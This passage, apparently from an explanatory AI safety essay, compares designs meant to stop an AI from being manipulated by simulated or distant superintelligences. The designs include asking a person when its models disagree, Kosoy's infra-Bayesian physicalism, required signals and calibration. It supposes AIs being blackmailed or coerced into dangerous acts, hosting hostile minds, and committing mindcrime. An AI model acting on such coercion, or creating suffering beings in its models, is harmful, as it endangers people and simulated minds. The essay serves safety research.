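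An imitator may work faster than a chemist, but it can't design an enzyme that no chemist would have designed. Cohen and colleagues also prove a version of their result for predicting sequences in general. The AI's designers might therefore apply the same rule to forecasts about proteins, and have the AI run an experiment whenever its leading models disagree.

### Describing the world from outside

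Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, tries to remove the cause of the simulators' advantage, which is the extra bits an ordinary learning AI needs to specify its own viewpoint. Kosoy calls these "bridge rules" because they translate particles and fields into the pixels of the AI's camera. Simulators could save a hundred bits by writing the AI's observations into something simpler, such as the spins of electrons.

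Kosoy's AI starts with a description of the world from no particular viewpoint. It knows its own program, searches the described world for places where that program is running, and expects to see whatever inputs the program receives there. It therefore needs no separate bridge rules to connect the description to its inputs. In Kosoy's example, someone throws a towel over a camera. An ordinary AI could take seriously the idea that the laws of physics change whenever all its pixels go black, because that is a simple event from its point of view. In a description with no viewpoint, that law would have to single out one camera, which would make it very contrived.

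The "infra-Bayesian" part deals with a world too complicated for the AI to model completely. The AI keeps a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the plan with the best worst case across the set. The formalism is also about which computations the universe runs, so a million identical copies of one computation should count no more than a single copy.

Kosoy conjectures that AIs of this kind in the same universe would reach the same conclusions from shared evidence. If so, an AI could not become convinced that it was in a simulation unless people with the same evidence also had reason to think so. As of the 2022 interview, she had not proved the conjecture, and nobody had found an efficient general algorithm for such an AI.

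The theory also requires the AI to prefer, roughly, that the universe run more computations. A threat to create people and torment them could not move such an AI, because it could not regard any additional world as worse than nothing. For the same reason, it could not object to committing mindcrime by creating suffering beings in its own models.

### How the designs compare with exclusion

| Design | Harm it covers | What designers must specify | Cost in competence |
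|---|---|---|---|
| Excluding the topic | All four dangers on Arbital's list, but not simulators hidden in a prior | Which models are about distant minds | Small for most bounded tasks |
| Refusing or redirecting threats | Blackmail | What counts as a threat, and a harmless goal that is equally attractive to threaten | Small, unless the AI mistakes fair offers for threats |
| Ignoring some worlds | Environment coercion and some blackmail | The event that turns the AI on, and which worlds count as simulated | Severe if the AI's world really is simulated |
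| Limits on utility and probability | Blackmail with huge stakes and tiny odds | The scale, the floor and how to divide the possibilities | The AI may halt over, or overlook, rare but real dangers |
| Requiring a direct signal | Visibly dangerous acts, whatever belief causes them | The signal, and which actions need it | Delay |
| Asking when models disagree | Deceitful hypotheses, including simulators in a prior | A set of models that includes the correct one, and a value for α | Many questions, and no better than the person if the AI imitates one |
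| Physicalism | Simulators that gain from simpler bridge rules | The AI's own program and a new kind of prior | Unknown, because there is no practical algorithm |

None of the six alternatives prevents mindcrime, because each lets the AI build the model and either intervenes only afterwards or changes what the AI believes and wants. They also mostly fail to protect against a hostile mind running inside the AI, although the signal might stop such a mind from using the laboratory. To prevent either harm, designers have to restrict the models themselves.

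Unlike exclusion, asking a person when models disagree works even if nobody knows that one of the models contains simulators. A laboratory could combine this with a required signal and a ban on detailed models of minds, since the three don't interfere with each other. Refusal combines less well with exclusion, because an AI that is sure it would refuse has less reason to stay ignorant.

### Whether the AI could judge the danger itself

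If developers have to make an AI well calibrated about its own robustness anyway, as Christiano argued on Arbital, the choice between these designs matters much less. An AI is well calibrated if, among the computations it considers 99% likely to be safe, about 99% are. Such an AI could think about distant minds only when that was safe, so developers wouldn't have to forbid the subject.

The argument is persuasive for an AI that already directs most of its own reasoning, because banning one topic would leave it exposed to many other thoughts that could corrupt it. But calibration only describes how often the AI is right on average. If it runs 10,000 computations that it correctly rates as 99.9% safe, about ten will still go wrong. The AI would also have to be cautious enough to turn down a small risk of a very large harm. And good calibration about its own robustness would not prevent mindcrime.

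Before relying on the AI's judgment, developers would also need evidence that it was well calibrated about extremely rare failures. To be 95% confident that fewer than one computation in a million fails, they would have to observe about three million independent trials without a failure. With a hostile superintelligence, one failure during those trials could be fatal.
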